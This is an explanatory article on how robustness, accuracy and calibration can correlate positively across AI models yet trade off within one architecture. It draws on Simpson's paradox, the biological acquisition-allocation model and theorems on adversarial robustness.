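# Why robustness, accuracy and calibration can rise together across AI models yet trade off within one

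## The properties compared and the two levels of comparison

Researchers measure the accuracy, robustness and calibration of trained AI models. An accurate model gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. A robust model still gives the right answer when someone alters the input to cause a mistake. A well-calibrated model reports confidence levels that match how often its answers are right. A program that reads X-rays correctly nine times in ten is less useful if a faint speckle on the image changes its diagnosis, or if it reports 99% confidence in the diagnoses it gets wrong.

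Researchers who compare many models often find that the larger and better-trained ones do better on several properties at once. Researchers who retrain a single model to resist attack often find that its accuracy on ordinary inputs falls. Neither pattern is universal, but both can hold in the same set of models, because a correlation across models is a separate quantity from a trade-off within one.

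### Measuring accuracy, robustness and calibration

Take a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of $K$ classes. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the class it picks for input $x$ when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. *Clean accuracy* is the share of $n$ unaltered test inputs for which the model picks the true label $y_i$:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

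The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that labels nine of ten photographs correctly has a clean accuracy of 90%.

For *robust accuracy*, an attacker may add a change $\delta$ to each input, provided that its size stays within a limit $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. An input counts only if the model gets it right under every permitted change:

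$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Suppose the attacker can make the model misclassify four of the nine photographs it had right. Robust accuracy is then 50%. The attacker is allowed to leave a photograph unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs. The figure also means little without $\varepsilon$, since a larger budget can lower it but never raise it.

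Researchers cannot test every permitted change to an image, so they usually run an attack algorithm and count the images the model still classifies correctly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how far safety benchmarks track general ability, attacked image classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD) at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. PGD finds the small pixel change that would increase the model's error fastest, takes a step in that direction, brings the image back within the limit $\varepsilon$ if the step exceeded it, and repeats. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, 8/255 lets every pixel shift by about 3% of the brightness range. A weak attack misses some changes that would cause errors, so it overestimates robust accuracy.

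*Calibration error* compares confidence with results. In the example that Ren and colleagues use, rain should fall on 70% of the days for which a perfectly calibrated weather model predicts a 70% chance of it. Their measure is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, where $C$ is the model's confidence in the class it picked and $\hat{Y}$ is that class:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

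In practice, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the RMS error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.07$. The expected calibration error, a related measure, averages the absolute gaps and is 0.05 here.

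The *Brier score* looks at the whole set of probabilities $p_k$ that the model assigns to the $K$ classes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k-\mathbf{1}[Y=k]\right)^2\right]$$

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so two perfectly calibrated models can have very different Brier scores. With two classes, for example, a perfectly calibrated model that always assigns 50% confidence to its prediction is right half the time and has a Brier score of 0.25. One that always assigns 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. It scores $(0.1^2+0.1^2)/2 = 0.01$ on each input it gets right and 0.81 on each input it gets wrong, so its Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$.

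Lower values are better for both calibration measures, while higher values are better for the two accuracies. Calibration "rises" with accuracy when calibration error falls as accuracy increases, so a negative correlation between accuracy and calibration error means that both properties improve together. Before computing any correlations, Ren and colleagues rescaled their safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a better model.

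### Adversarial training

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to make it fail. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the right label. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

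$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change to each input while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of inputs, the program runs a few steps of an attack such as PGD, then updates the weights on the altered batch as it would on ordinary data. Each update changes which alterations do the most harm, so the program has to repeat the search for every batch, which takes a lot of computation.

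If a model's loss is 0.1 on an unaltered photograph of a cat and 2.3 after the worst change within the budget, ordinary training gains almost nothing more from the photograph, while adversarial training tries to reduce the loss of 2.3.

When the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0, no change to the input is permitted, and the formula reduces to ordinary training. Some variants have separate loss terms for unaltered and altered inputs, and the researcher chooses the weight on the robustness term. Both that weight and $\varepsilon$ are *training settings*, which a researcher can vary while keeping architecture and size fixed. The $\varepsilon$ used in training need not equal the $\varepsilon$ used in the test. To see the effect of changing a setting, a researcher trains models with different budgets and scores them all against the same attack.

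### Four comparisons

The meaning of "more robust models are less accurate" depends on which models the speaker is comparing, and at least four comparisons are common.

The broadest comparison is between published models. Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat models from different developers for general ability, then computed the rank correlation between that score and the score on each safety benchmark. Each data point in such a study is a different model, so the result is an *across-model correlation*. The models differ in architecture, size, data, computing power and training method all at once, so the correlation alone cannot separate their effects.

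A narrower comparison is between sizes of one family. Developers often release one design in several sizes. The study by Ren and colleagues, for example, includes both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3. Staying inside a family removes most of the differences between developers, though a developer may still tune the large version with more care. The data points are still different models, so this too gives an across-model correlation.

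Comparing training settings of one architecture is an experiment. A researcher trains the same network several times, changing only $\varepsilon$, so any difference in results beyond chance variation between runs is due to $\varepsilon$. If clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises, that is a *within-model trade-off*. "One model" here means one architecture at one size, even though each setting produces its own weights.

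Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during a training run. Comparing them varies only the amount of training, while architecture, size and training setting stay fixed. This is easy to confuse with comparing settings, but the two comparisons can give different results. A half-trained network does badly at nearly everything, so clean and robust accuracy may rise together for much of a run even if a higher $\varepsilon$ would have lowered clean accuracy at the end. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they measure people repeatedly. Moeller (2022), in *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science*, advises them to trace each person's path over time before grouping people with similar paths, because group averages do not show how many individuals moved in which direction. For checkpoints, that means plotting each training run separately.

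### Simpson's paradox in nine invented models

Simpson's paradox is an association that holds within every group but vanishes or reverses in the combined data. A hypothetical laboratory trains a network in three sizes, each at a low, a middle and a high $\varepsilon$, and scores all nine models against the same attack. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Size | Low training ε | Middle training ε | High training ε | Average |
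|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80, 40 | 76, 44 | 72, 48 | 76, 44 |
| Medium | 86, 48 | 82, 52 | 78, 56 | 82, 52 |
| Large | 92, 56 | 88, 60 | 84, 64 | 88, 60 |

Along any row, each step up in $\varepsilon$ raises robust accuracy by four points and lowers clean accuracy by four, so the correlation within each size is exactly −1. Down the column of averages, each step up in size adds six points of clean accuracy and eight of robust accuracy, so the correlation is exactly +1. The *pooled correlation*, computed over all nine models regardless of size, is about +0.50.

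That last number comes from adding the two patterns together. A correlation is $S_{xy}/\sqrt{S_{xx}S_{yy}}$, where $S_{xy}$ multiplies each model's distance from the overall average in clean accuracy by its distance in robust accuracy and sums the products, while $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ sum the squared distances. Each of these sums splits into a part from differences within sizes and a part from differences between size averages:

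$$S_{xy} = -96 + 288 = 192,\qquad S_{xx} = 96 + 216 = 312,\qquad S_{yy} = 96 + 384 = 480$$

The result is $192/\sqrt{312 \times 480} \approx 0.50$. It is positive only because the sizes lie further apart than the settings. Suppose the laboratory had tried a wider range of $\varepsilon$, so that each row ran twice as far in both directions, from (84, 36) to (68, 52) for the small network. The correlation within sizes would still be −1 and the correlation between averages still +1, but the pooled correlation would drop to about −0.14. A pooled correlation therefore depends partly on the choice of settings, which is why statisticians often estimate the within-group and between-group slopes separately.

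Now suppose that the laboratory publishes only one model of each size. It can choose the three models in 27 ways, and clean and robust accuracy correlate positively in all of them. An outsider who sees only the published models has no sign of the trade-off that the laboratory's engineers meet each time they change $\varepsilon$. A strong correlation also does not mean that the large models are safe from attack. Moeller points out that correlations concern rank relative to the rest of the sample and carry no information about absolute level. Even the most robust of the nine models fails on 36% of inputs under attack.

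The textbook version of the paradox uses counts, such as patients who did or did not recover. The nine models show its continuous form, which has two measured quantities instead of two yes-or-no variables. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, note that the continuous form is often called Robinson's paradox. The statistician Colin Blyth, who named Simpson's paradox in 1972, credited G. W. Haggstrom with a picture that fits the nine models well. In it, short line segments each slope steeply down but sit progressively higher towards the right, so that together they look like one rising line. Curated SQL's *Simpson’s Paradox Explained* reproduces Blyth's passage describing it.

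### Where the paradox comes from and when to expect it

Karl Pearson described the effect in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). Edward Simpson's short 1951 paper made it famous. In his example, half of the treated patients recover (20 of 40), and so do half of the untreated patients (6 of 12). Yet the treated do better among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The association vanishes in the combined data but does not reverse. It vanishes because men recover more often than women whether or not they are treated, and women make up most of the treated group.

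A year before Simpson, the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* drew the distinction that matters most for AI models, between correlations across individuals and correlations across groups. Robinson defined an individual correlation as one whose units are indivisible, such as people. In the 1930 US census, foreign-born people were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate, with a correlation of about 0.12 across persons. Across states, the correlation was about −0.53, meaning that states with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy. Inferring the individual relationship from the state figures would therefore give the wrong direction.

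A reversal can occur only if the grouping variable is related to both of the quantities compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this theorem for counts, and it also holds for the sums above. If the three sizes had the same average clean accuracy, the between-size part of $S_{xy}$ would be zero and the pooled correlation would be negative, like the correlation within each size.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often this happens in real data. Pavlides and Perlman simulated random tables of counts and found full reversals in 1.67% of them. Kievit and colleagues call that a cause for concern because published reports of the paradox are much rarer, but according to the encyclopedia, the same simulations suggest that the paradox should not be frequent. The simulations are weak evidence about AI models, because random tables have no built-in link between group and outcome,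 while model size is often correlated with both clean and robust accuracy.

Kievit and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox is most likely when someone draws an inference across levels, from a population to its subgroups or from differences between people to changes within one person. Their clearest example is speed and accuracy. People who answer test questions faster than others also tend to answer more accurately, yet any one person who hurries makes more mistakes, so it would be wrong to advise someone to hurry because fast people do well. A correlation between people is compatible with any effect of an intervention on one person, including an effect of the opposite sign, so they recommend intervening as the strongest test. Retraining one architecture with a different $\varepsilon$ is an intervention of this kind.

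Dividing the data into groups can also mislead. Average verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but fell among students with each school grade from A+ to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to grade inflation. As teachers marked more generously, the best B students became A− students, which lowered the average of both groups. The combined average was the better guide, because the change under study had also moved students between groups. Grouping AI models by size avoids this problem, since a researcher fixes the size before choosing $\varepsilon$. Grouping them by clean accuracy would reintroduce it, because changing $\varepsilon$ can move a model from one accuracy band to another.

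## How a shared resource produces both signs

Simpson's paradox describes a pattern without explaining what causes it. Evolutionary biologists have worked out a possible cause in animals. An animal has limited energy and cannot use the same energy for both raising young and its own upkeep, so animals that reproduce more should survive less well. Without this trade-off, natural selection would maximise every useful trait at once. Yet biologists who compare wild animals often do not find the expected negative correlation, as Bliard, Martin and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade-offs*.

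Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong proposed an explanation in 1986. Biologists call it the Y model because one stream of resources forks into two. Household spending works the same way. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but families with expensive houses still tend to have expensive cars, because some families have far more money than others.

### The acquisition-allocation model

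Suppose that an individual acquires an amount $T$ of some resource. It gives a share $B$ to one trait and the remaining share, $1-B$, to another:

$$X = BT,\qquad Y = (1-B)T$$

For an individual with a fixed $T$, every unit added to $X$ comes out of $Y$, so a trade-off within each individual is an assumption of the model. The remaining question is whether $X$ and $Y$ also correlate negatively across a population in which both $T$ and $B$ vary.

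Let $m$ be the mean of $B$ and $\bar T$ the mean of $T$, and assume that $T$ and $B$ are independent, so that knowing how much an individual acquired gives no clue to how it divides it. The covariance of two quantities, which has the same sign as their correlation, is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Since the mean of $B^2$ is $m^2+\mathrm{var}(B)$, the mean of the product is

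$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[B(1-B)]\;\mathbb{E}[T^2]=\left(m(1-m)-\mathrm{var}(B)\right)\left(\bar T^2+\mathrm{var}(T)\right)$$

The product of the means is $m(1-m)\bar T^2$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)=m(1-m)\,\mathrm{var}(T)-\mathrm{var}(B)\left(\bar T^2+\mathrm{var}(T)\right)$$

The first term comes from differences in acquisition. If everyone used the same share $m$, individuals with a larger $T$ would have more of both traits, and the covariance would be $m(1-m)\,\mathrm{var}(T)$. The second term comes from differences in allocation. Among individuals who all acquired the same $T$, the covariance is $-T^2\,\mathrm{var}(B)$, and averaging this over the population gives the second term. The sign of the correlation depends on which term is larger.

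The four populations in the table all have a mean $T$ of 100 and an even average split, $m=0.5$. They differ only in the two standard deviations (SD).

| SD of T | SD of B | Acquisition term | Allocation term | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | 225 | −27.25 | 197.75 | +0.78 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 225 | −109 | 116 | +0.35 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 25 | −25.25 | −0.25 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 25 | −101 | −76 | −0.60 |

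The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two traits' standard deviations. With an even average split, both traits have the same variance, $(m^2+\mathrm{var}(B))(\bar T^2+\mathrm{var}(T))-m^2\bar T^2$, so that product equals the variance. In the first row the variance is 252.25 and the correlation is $197.75/252.25\approx 0.78$. In the last row the variance is 126 and the correlation is $-76/126\approx -0.60$.

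Animals in the first and last populations face the same one-for-one trade-off, but a biologist who saw only the correlations would probably conclude that those in the first did not.

Biologists usually summarise the result in words: the trade-off disappears from view when individuals vary more in acquisition than in allocation. Taken literally, as a comparison of the two variances, the rule fails. In the last row the variance of $T$ is 100 and the variance of $B$ is 0.01, ten thousand times smaller, and the correlation is still strongly negative. $T$ is an amount and $B$ is a fraction, so their variances are in different units. Rearranging the formula gives a comparison that works. The correlation is positive when

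$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(T)}{\bar T^2+\mathrm{var}(T)} > \frac{\mathrm{var}(B)}{m(1-m)}$$

The SD of $B$ needed to make the correlation negative depends on the spread of $T$ relative to its mean. When $T$ has an SD of 30, the SD of $B$ has to exceed about 0.144, but when $T$ has an SD of 10, slightly less than 0.05 is enough.

### When allocation depends on acquisition

The main criticism of the model concerns its assumption that how much food an animal finds is independent of how it divides that food. Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?*, call this assumption too restrictive for the range of allocation strategies that animals use, citing Descamps and colleagues. An animal that finds plenty of food may well divide it differently from one that is nearly starving.

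Once $B$ depends on $T$, differences in acquisition can produce either sign, and the formula above no longer applies. Suppose poor individuals acquire 80 units and split them evenly, 40 and 40, while rich individuals acquire 120 and give 70% to the first trait, for a split of 84 and 36. The correlation across the population is −1, even though individuals with equal resources split them identically. If the rich instead give 60% to the first trait, they have 72 and 48, so both traits are higher among the rich and the correlation is +1.

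Most organisms also divide their resources among more than two traits. An animal may use its energy for growth, immunity, reproduction and several other things, and it can increase one by cutting a third that nobody measured. *The improbability of detecting trade-offs and some practical solutions* reports that these extra uses weaken both negative and positive relationships between traits. The same paper links positive relationships to strongly right-skewed resource distributions, in which most individuals have little and a few have a great deal. In the two-trait model with independent $T$ and $B$, the correlation depends on $T$ only through its mean and variance, so a long tail matters only through the variance it adds.

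### Evidence from animals

The model predicts that changing how individuals allocate a resource and comparing different individuals can give opposite signs. The closest test comes from studies of birds. Researchers can add chicks to a nest, which forces the parents to work harder than they otherwise would, and record whether the parents survive to the next year. They can also leave the nests alone and compare the survival of parents that naturally laid more or fewer eggs.

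Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, pooled 58 experimental and 20 observational results. They measured how a proportional increase in clutch size changed the parents' log odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. In the experiments, extra chicks lowered the parents' survival, with an effect of −0.27 (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.04). In the natural comparisons, parents that laid larger clutches survived better, with an effect of +0.39 (0.06 to 0.71).

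Winder and colleagues accept that raising extra chicks has a cost, although their paper's title seems to contradict that experimental result. They estimate that the cost is too small to limit clutch size within a species, and they suggest that it appears mainly when researchers push birds beyond their natural range. Across species, those that produce more young tend to live shorter lives. The relationship between number of young and survival is negative under experiment, positive between members of a species and negative between species.

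These results call for caution because when Winder and colleagues measured clutch size in eggs, or standardised it, neither the experimental nor the natural effect differed clearly from zero, although the two still differed clearly from each other. The positive natural effect may also have a cause unrelated to acquisition, since a bird whose health is already failing may lay fewer eggs and die soon after.

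Genes seemed a better place to look for the trade-off, since a gene that speeds up growth but shortens lifespan should make the genetic correlation between the two negative. In *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs at the genetic level?*, Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2023) collected 1,356 genetic correlations between traits from animal studies. The 543 that involved survival averaged +0.19 on a scale close to that of an ordinary correlation, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.31. The other 813, between traits such as growth and fertility, averaged +0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

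Results vary widely around those averages. For survival, Chang and colleagues would expect 95% of similar results to fall between about −0.76 and +0.88, once converted to ordinary correlations. Most of the estimates also came from laboratories, where animals usually eat as much as they like and may never face a trade-off between growth and survival. Genes can affect both how much of a resource an animal acquires and how the animal divides it, so studying traits at the genetic level does not remove the masking that the model describes.

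A positive correlation alone cannot show that differences in acquisition are hiding a trade-off, because there may be no trade-off. Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth (2024), in *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, found that burying beetles which cared for their larvae longer also lived longer afterwards, and inferred that some parents had acquired more resources before breeding. They had given every parent the same carcass mass and the same number of larvae, which rules out some other explanations. But they had no direct measure of what each beetle had acquired earlier, so the inference rests largely on the positive correlation it is supposed to explain.

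Douhard and colleagues used livestock studies, in which researchers can record how much each animal eats, to ask whether breeding for higher output takes energy away from maintenance. They found little support for this. Selecting animals to need less feed per unit of product did generally reduce the energy they spent on maintenance, but without reducing survival or later reproduction. Yet breeders often report that more productive animals have worse health or fertility, even where feed is plentiful. Douhard and colleagues suggest that animals may run short of time to eat and process food before they run short of food. A trade-off can come from a shortage of something other than the most obvious resource.

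*How resource acquisition influences the detection of trade-offs* (2025) reports the most direct challenge to the model, from an experiment on male Australian field crickets. The researchers fed the crickets a continuous range of diets, then drew samples from them with different distributions of acquisition. According to the model, samples with a wide spread of acquisition should have shown weaker trade-offs. They found trade-offs, most clearly between immune function and traits that matter after mating, but the spread had no systematic effect on their strength. The researchers suspect that the complexity of allocation, with its many branches, matters more.

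The bird studies are good evidence that an intervention and a comparison between individuals can give opposite signs. It is much less certain that the ratio of the two variances determines the sign in real animals.

### What corresponds to T and B in AI models

In AI, $T$ would stand for whatever makes a model better in general, such as its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. $B$ would stand for a training setting, such as the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ or the weight on a robustness loss. The two traits would be clean accuracy and robust accuracy, or accuracy and calibration. A developer with more of $T$ can produce a model that is better on both traits, while an engineer who changes $B$ in a finished design trades some of one for the other.

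The analogy is loose in several places. Clean and robust accuracy do not add up to a fixed total as $X$ and $Y$ do. Neither can exceed 100%, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs, a constraint that has no counterpart for eggs and lifespan. Also, $\varepsilon$ is not literally a share of anything. Computing power comes closest to a resource that training divides, because with a fixed budget, more time searching for damaging changes to the inputs leaves less time for updating the weights. Most importantly, the biological model assumes a trade-off within an individual, whereas for neural networks, theorems and experiments are needed to determine whether one exists.

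The criticism about independence applies fully here too. A company with a large computing budget may also employ a large safety team and train more heavily for robustness, or it may put nearly everything into accuracy. In either case $B$ depends on $T$, so the correlation across published models reflects how developers allocate resources as well as the properties of networks.

Unlike field biologists studying wild sheep, AI researchers can choose $T$ and $B$ independently by training the same architecture at several sizes and settings.

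### How the choice of models sets the sign

The covariance formula has a between-group term and a within-group term, where a group is all individuals with the same $T$. The sum of products for the nine invented models split the same way, into 288 between sizes and −96 within sizes.

Bliard and colleagues give a formula for combining correlations from two levels, which also works for AI models:

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-R_1)(1-R_2)}$$

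Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of the variation in each property that lie between groups. Size accounts for 69% of the variation in clean accuracy among the nine models ($216/312$) and 80% of the variation in robust accuracy ($384/480$). The correlation between size averages is +1 and the correlation within sizes is −1, so

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{0.69\times 0.80}-\sqrt{0.31\times 0.20}\approx 0.74-0.25\approx 0.50$$

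Doubling the range of $\varepsilon$ makes the pooled correlation negative because it doubles each network's distances from the average clean and robust accuracy for its size, which quadruples their product. The within-size part becomes −384, while the between-size part stays at 288. Size now accounts for only 36% of the variation in clean accuracy and 50% of the variation in robust accuracy. The sign changes once the spread exceeds $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) times the original, although nothing about the networks has changed.

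Leaving out some of the sizes has similarly large effects:

| Models in the sample | Between-size part | Within-size part | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 288 | −96 | +0.50 |
| All three sizes, spread of settings doubled | 288 | −384 | −0.14 |
| Small and medium only | 72 | −64 | +0.06 |
| Small and large only | 288 | −64 | +0.63 |
| One size, three settings | 0 | −32 | −1 |
| Three sizes, one setting | 96 | 0 | +1 |

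With correct measurements, a researcher who tested only the small and medium networks would find almost no relationship, while one who left out the medium networks would find a fairly strong positive one.

The table assumes that the laboratory tries the same settings at every size. If it does not, even a sample with one model per size can give a negative correlation. Suppose that, with the doubled range, the laboratory publishes its small network trained at the lowest $\varepsilon$, its medium network at the middle one and its large network at the highest. Their clean accuracies are 84%, 82% and 80%, and their robust accuracies are 36%, 52% and 68%. The correlation is −1, and larger models appear to have lower clean accuracy. If the laboratory had used the lowest $\varepsilon$ throughout, clean accuracy would have been 84%, 90% and 96%, robust accuracy 36%, 44% and 52%, and the correlation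 +1. This is like the case in which animals with more food divide it differently from animals with less, with model size in place of food.

An outsider with one published model per size cannot separate the within-size correlation from the between-size one, because that takes at least two models of the same size with different settings. Field biologists face the same limit when they have only one measurement of each animal in a given year. Bliard and colleagues warn that the combined correlation is then most likely to mislead about differences among individuals when the correlations within and among individuals have opposite signs and most of the variation is within individuals. Collections of published models can have the same problem, since developers often release only one version of a design and may not disclose the settings they tried.

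## Theorems on when robustness must cost accuracy

Theorists have proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in some tasks, but they disagree about the cause. If the conflict comes from the data itself, even a perfect learner faces it, but if it comes from a shortage of training examples or parameters, a developer can reduce it by adding more.

### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

The best-known proof comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one fairly reliable feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ in the positive class and $-\eta$ in the negative class.

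When $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01 in the positive class, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only the reliable feature, which is right 95% of the time.

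Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a positive input moves that feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which is its mean in the negative class. The change is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, and far too small to turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1.

| Budget ε | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using the reliable feature |
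|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of evidence, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can escape the conflict. If $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. The classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% on both.

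The proof rests on inputs whose reliable feature points to one class and whose weak features point to the other. Without an attacker, 5% of inputs have this conflict, and their weak features are correct. An attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95%, whose reliable feature is correct, by making their weak features point to the wrong class. The classifier treats both cases alike because they produce the same kind of input. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of such cases, so under attack it misclassifies at least four-fifths of the 95%. It cannot make up for these errors on the remaining 5%, where the attack makes both the reliable and weak features point to the wrong class.

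Neither more data nor a larger network would help, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues also show that changing how a model is trained can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. With slightly stronger weak features ($\eta=0.04$ in the example), ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training with a large enough budget gives the weak features no weight, so both accuracies equal $p$. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation.

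The construction is still the standard example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) has a related result for simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input. Even with unlimited tasks and data, adversarial training leaves a constant excess error on unaltered inputs, except in a special case where robustness does not reduce accuracy. The constant depends on the data and $\varepsilon$, but not on the number of layers.

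### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the share of inputs that a model gets wrong under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. In the earlier example of ten photographs, the natural error of 10% and boundary error of 40% add up to a robust error of 50%.

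The equation holds for every classifier, but it cannot by itself imply a trade-off, because a better model might reduce both parts. Zhang and colleagues use an example to show that the parts can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes as wide as the budget, so there are ten stripes if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within 0.1 of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no boundary for an attacker to cross, so its robust error is also 50%.

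Widening the stripes relative to the budget removes the conflict, for example by keeping the ten stripes and cutting $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. The classifier that follows the stripes is then vulnerable only within 0.01 of one of the nine boundaries, a region that contains 18% of inputs. Its robust accuracy is 82%, and no classifier can do better, because near each boundary there are pairs of inputs with different labels exactly 0.02 apart. The attacker can move both members of a pair to the point halfway between them, where a classifier can give only one answer. One classifier is therefore best on both measures even though its robust accuracy is 18 points below its clean accuracy, so a gap between the two is not evidence of a trade-off.

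Zhang's team turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, $Y$ is the label (+1 or −1), and $\phi$ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second rewards giving the altered input $X'$ the same answer as the original. On the narrow stripes, a very large value of the training setting $\lambda$ leads to the classifier that follows them, and a very small value leads to the classifier that always answers "positive".

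If the stripes were as narrow as the perturbation budget, more data or a larger model would not help, because the labels would change over too short a distance. Zhang and colleagues analyse error over the whole population of inputs, so their theorems do not cover losses caused by a limited sample.

### Class separation in real images

The classes in real image data may not lie in closely spaced stripes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in four standard datasets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

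| Dataset | Typical budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Each pair contains images from two different classes. Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicates and very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget, so an attacker cannot move two images of different classes to the same point.

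Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust when classes are separated in this way. If members of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. A change smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classification stays correct. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change. The researchers attribute the trade-off to current training methods, which produce networks that do far better on their training images than on new ones, and conclude that it is not intrinsic to image classification.

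Their theorem requires the separation to hold for every image that could occur, but they measured it only on the images in the datasets. They acknowledge this difference and argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

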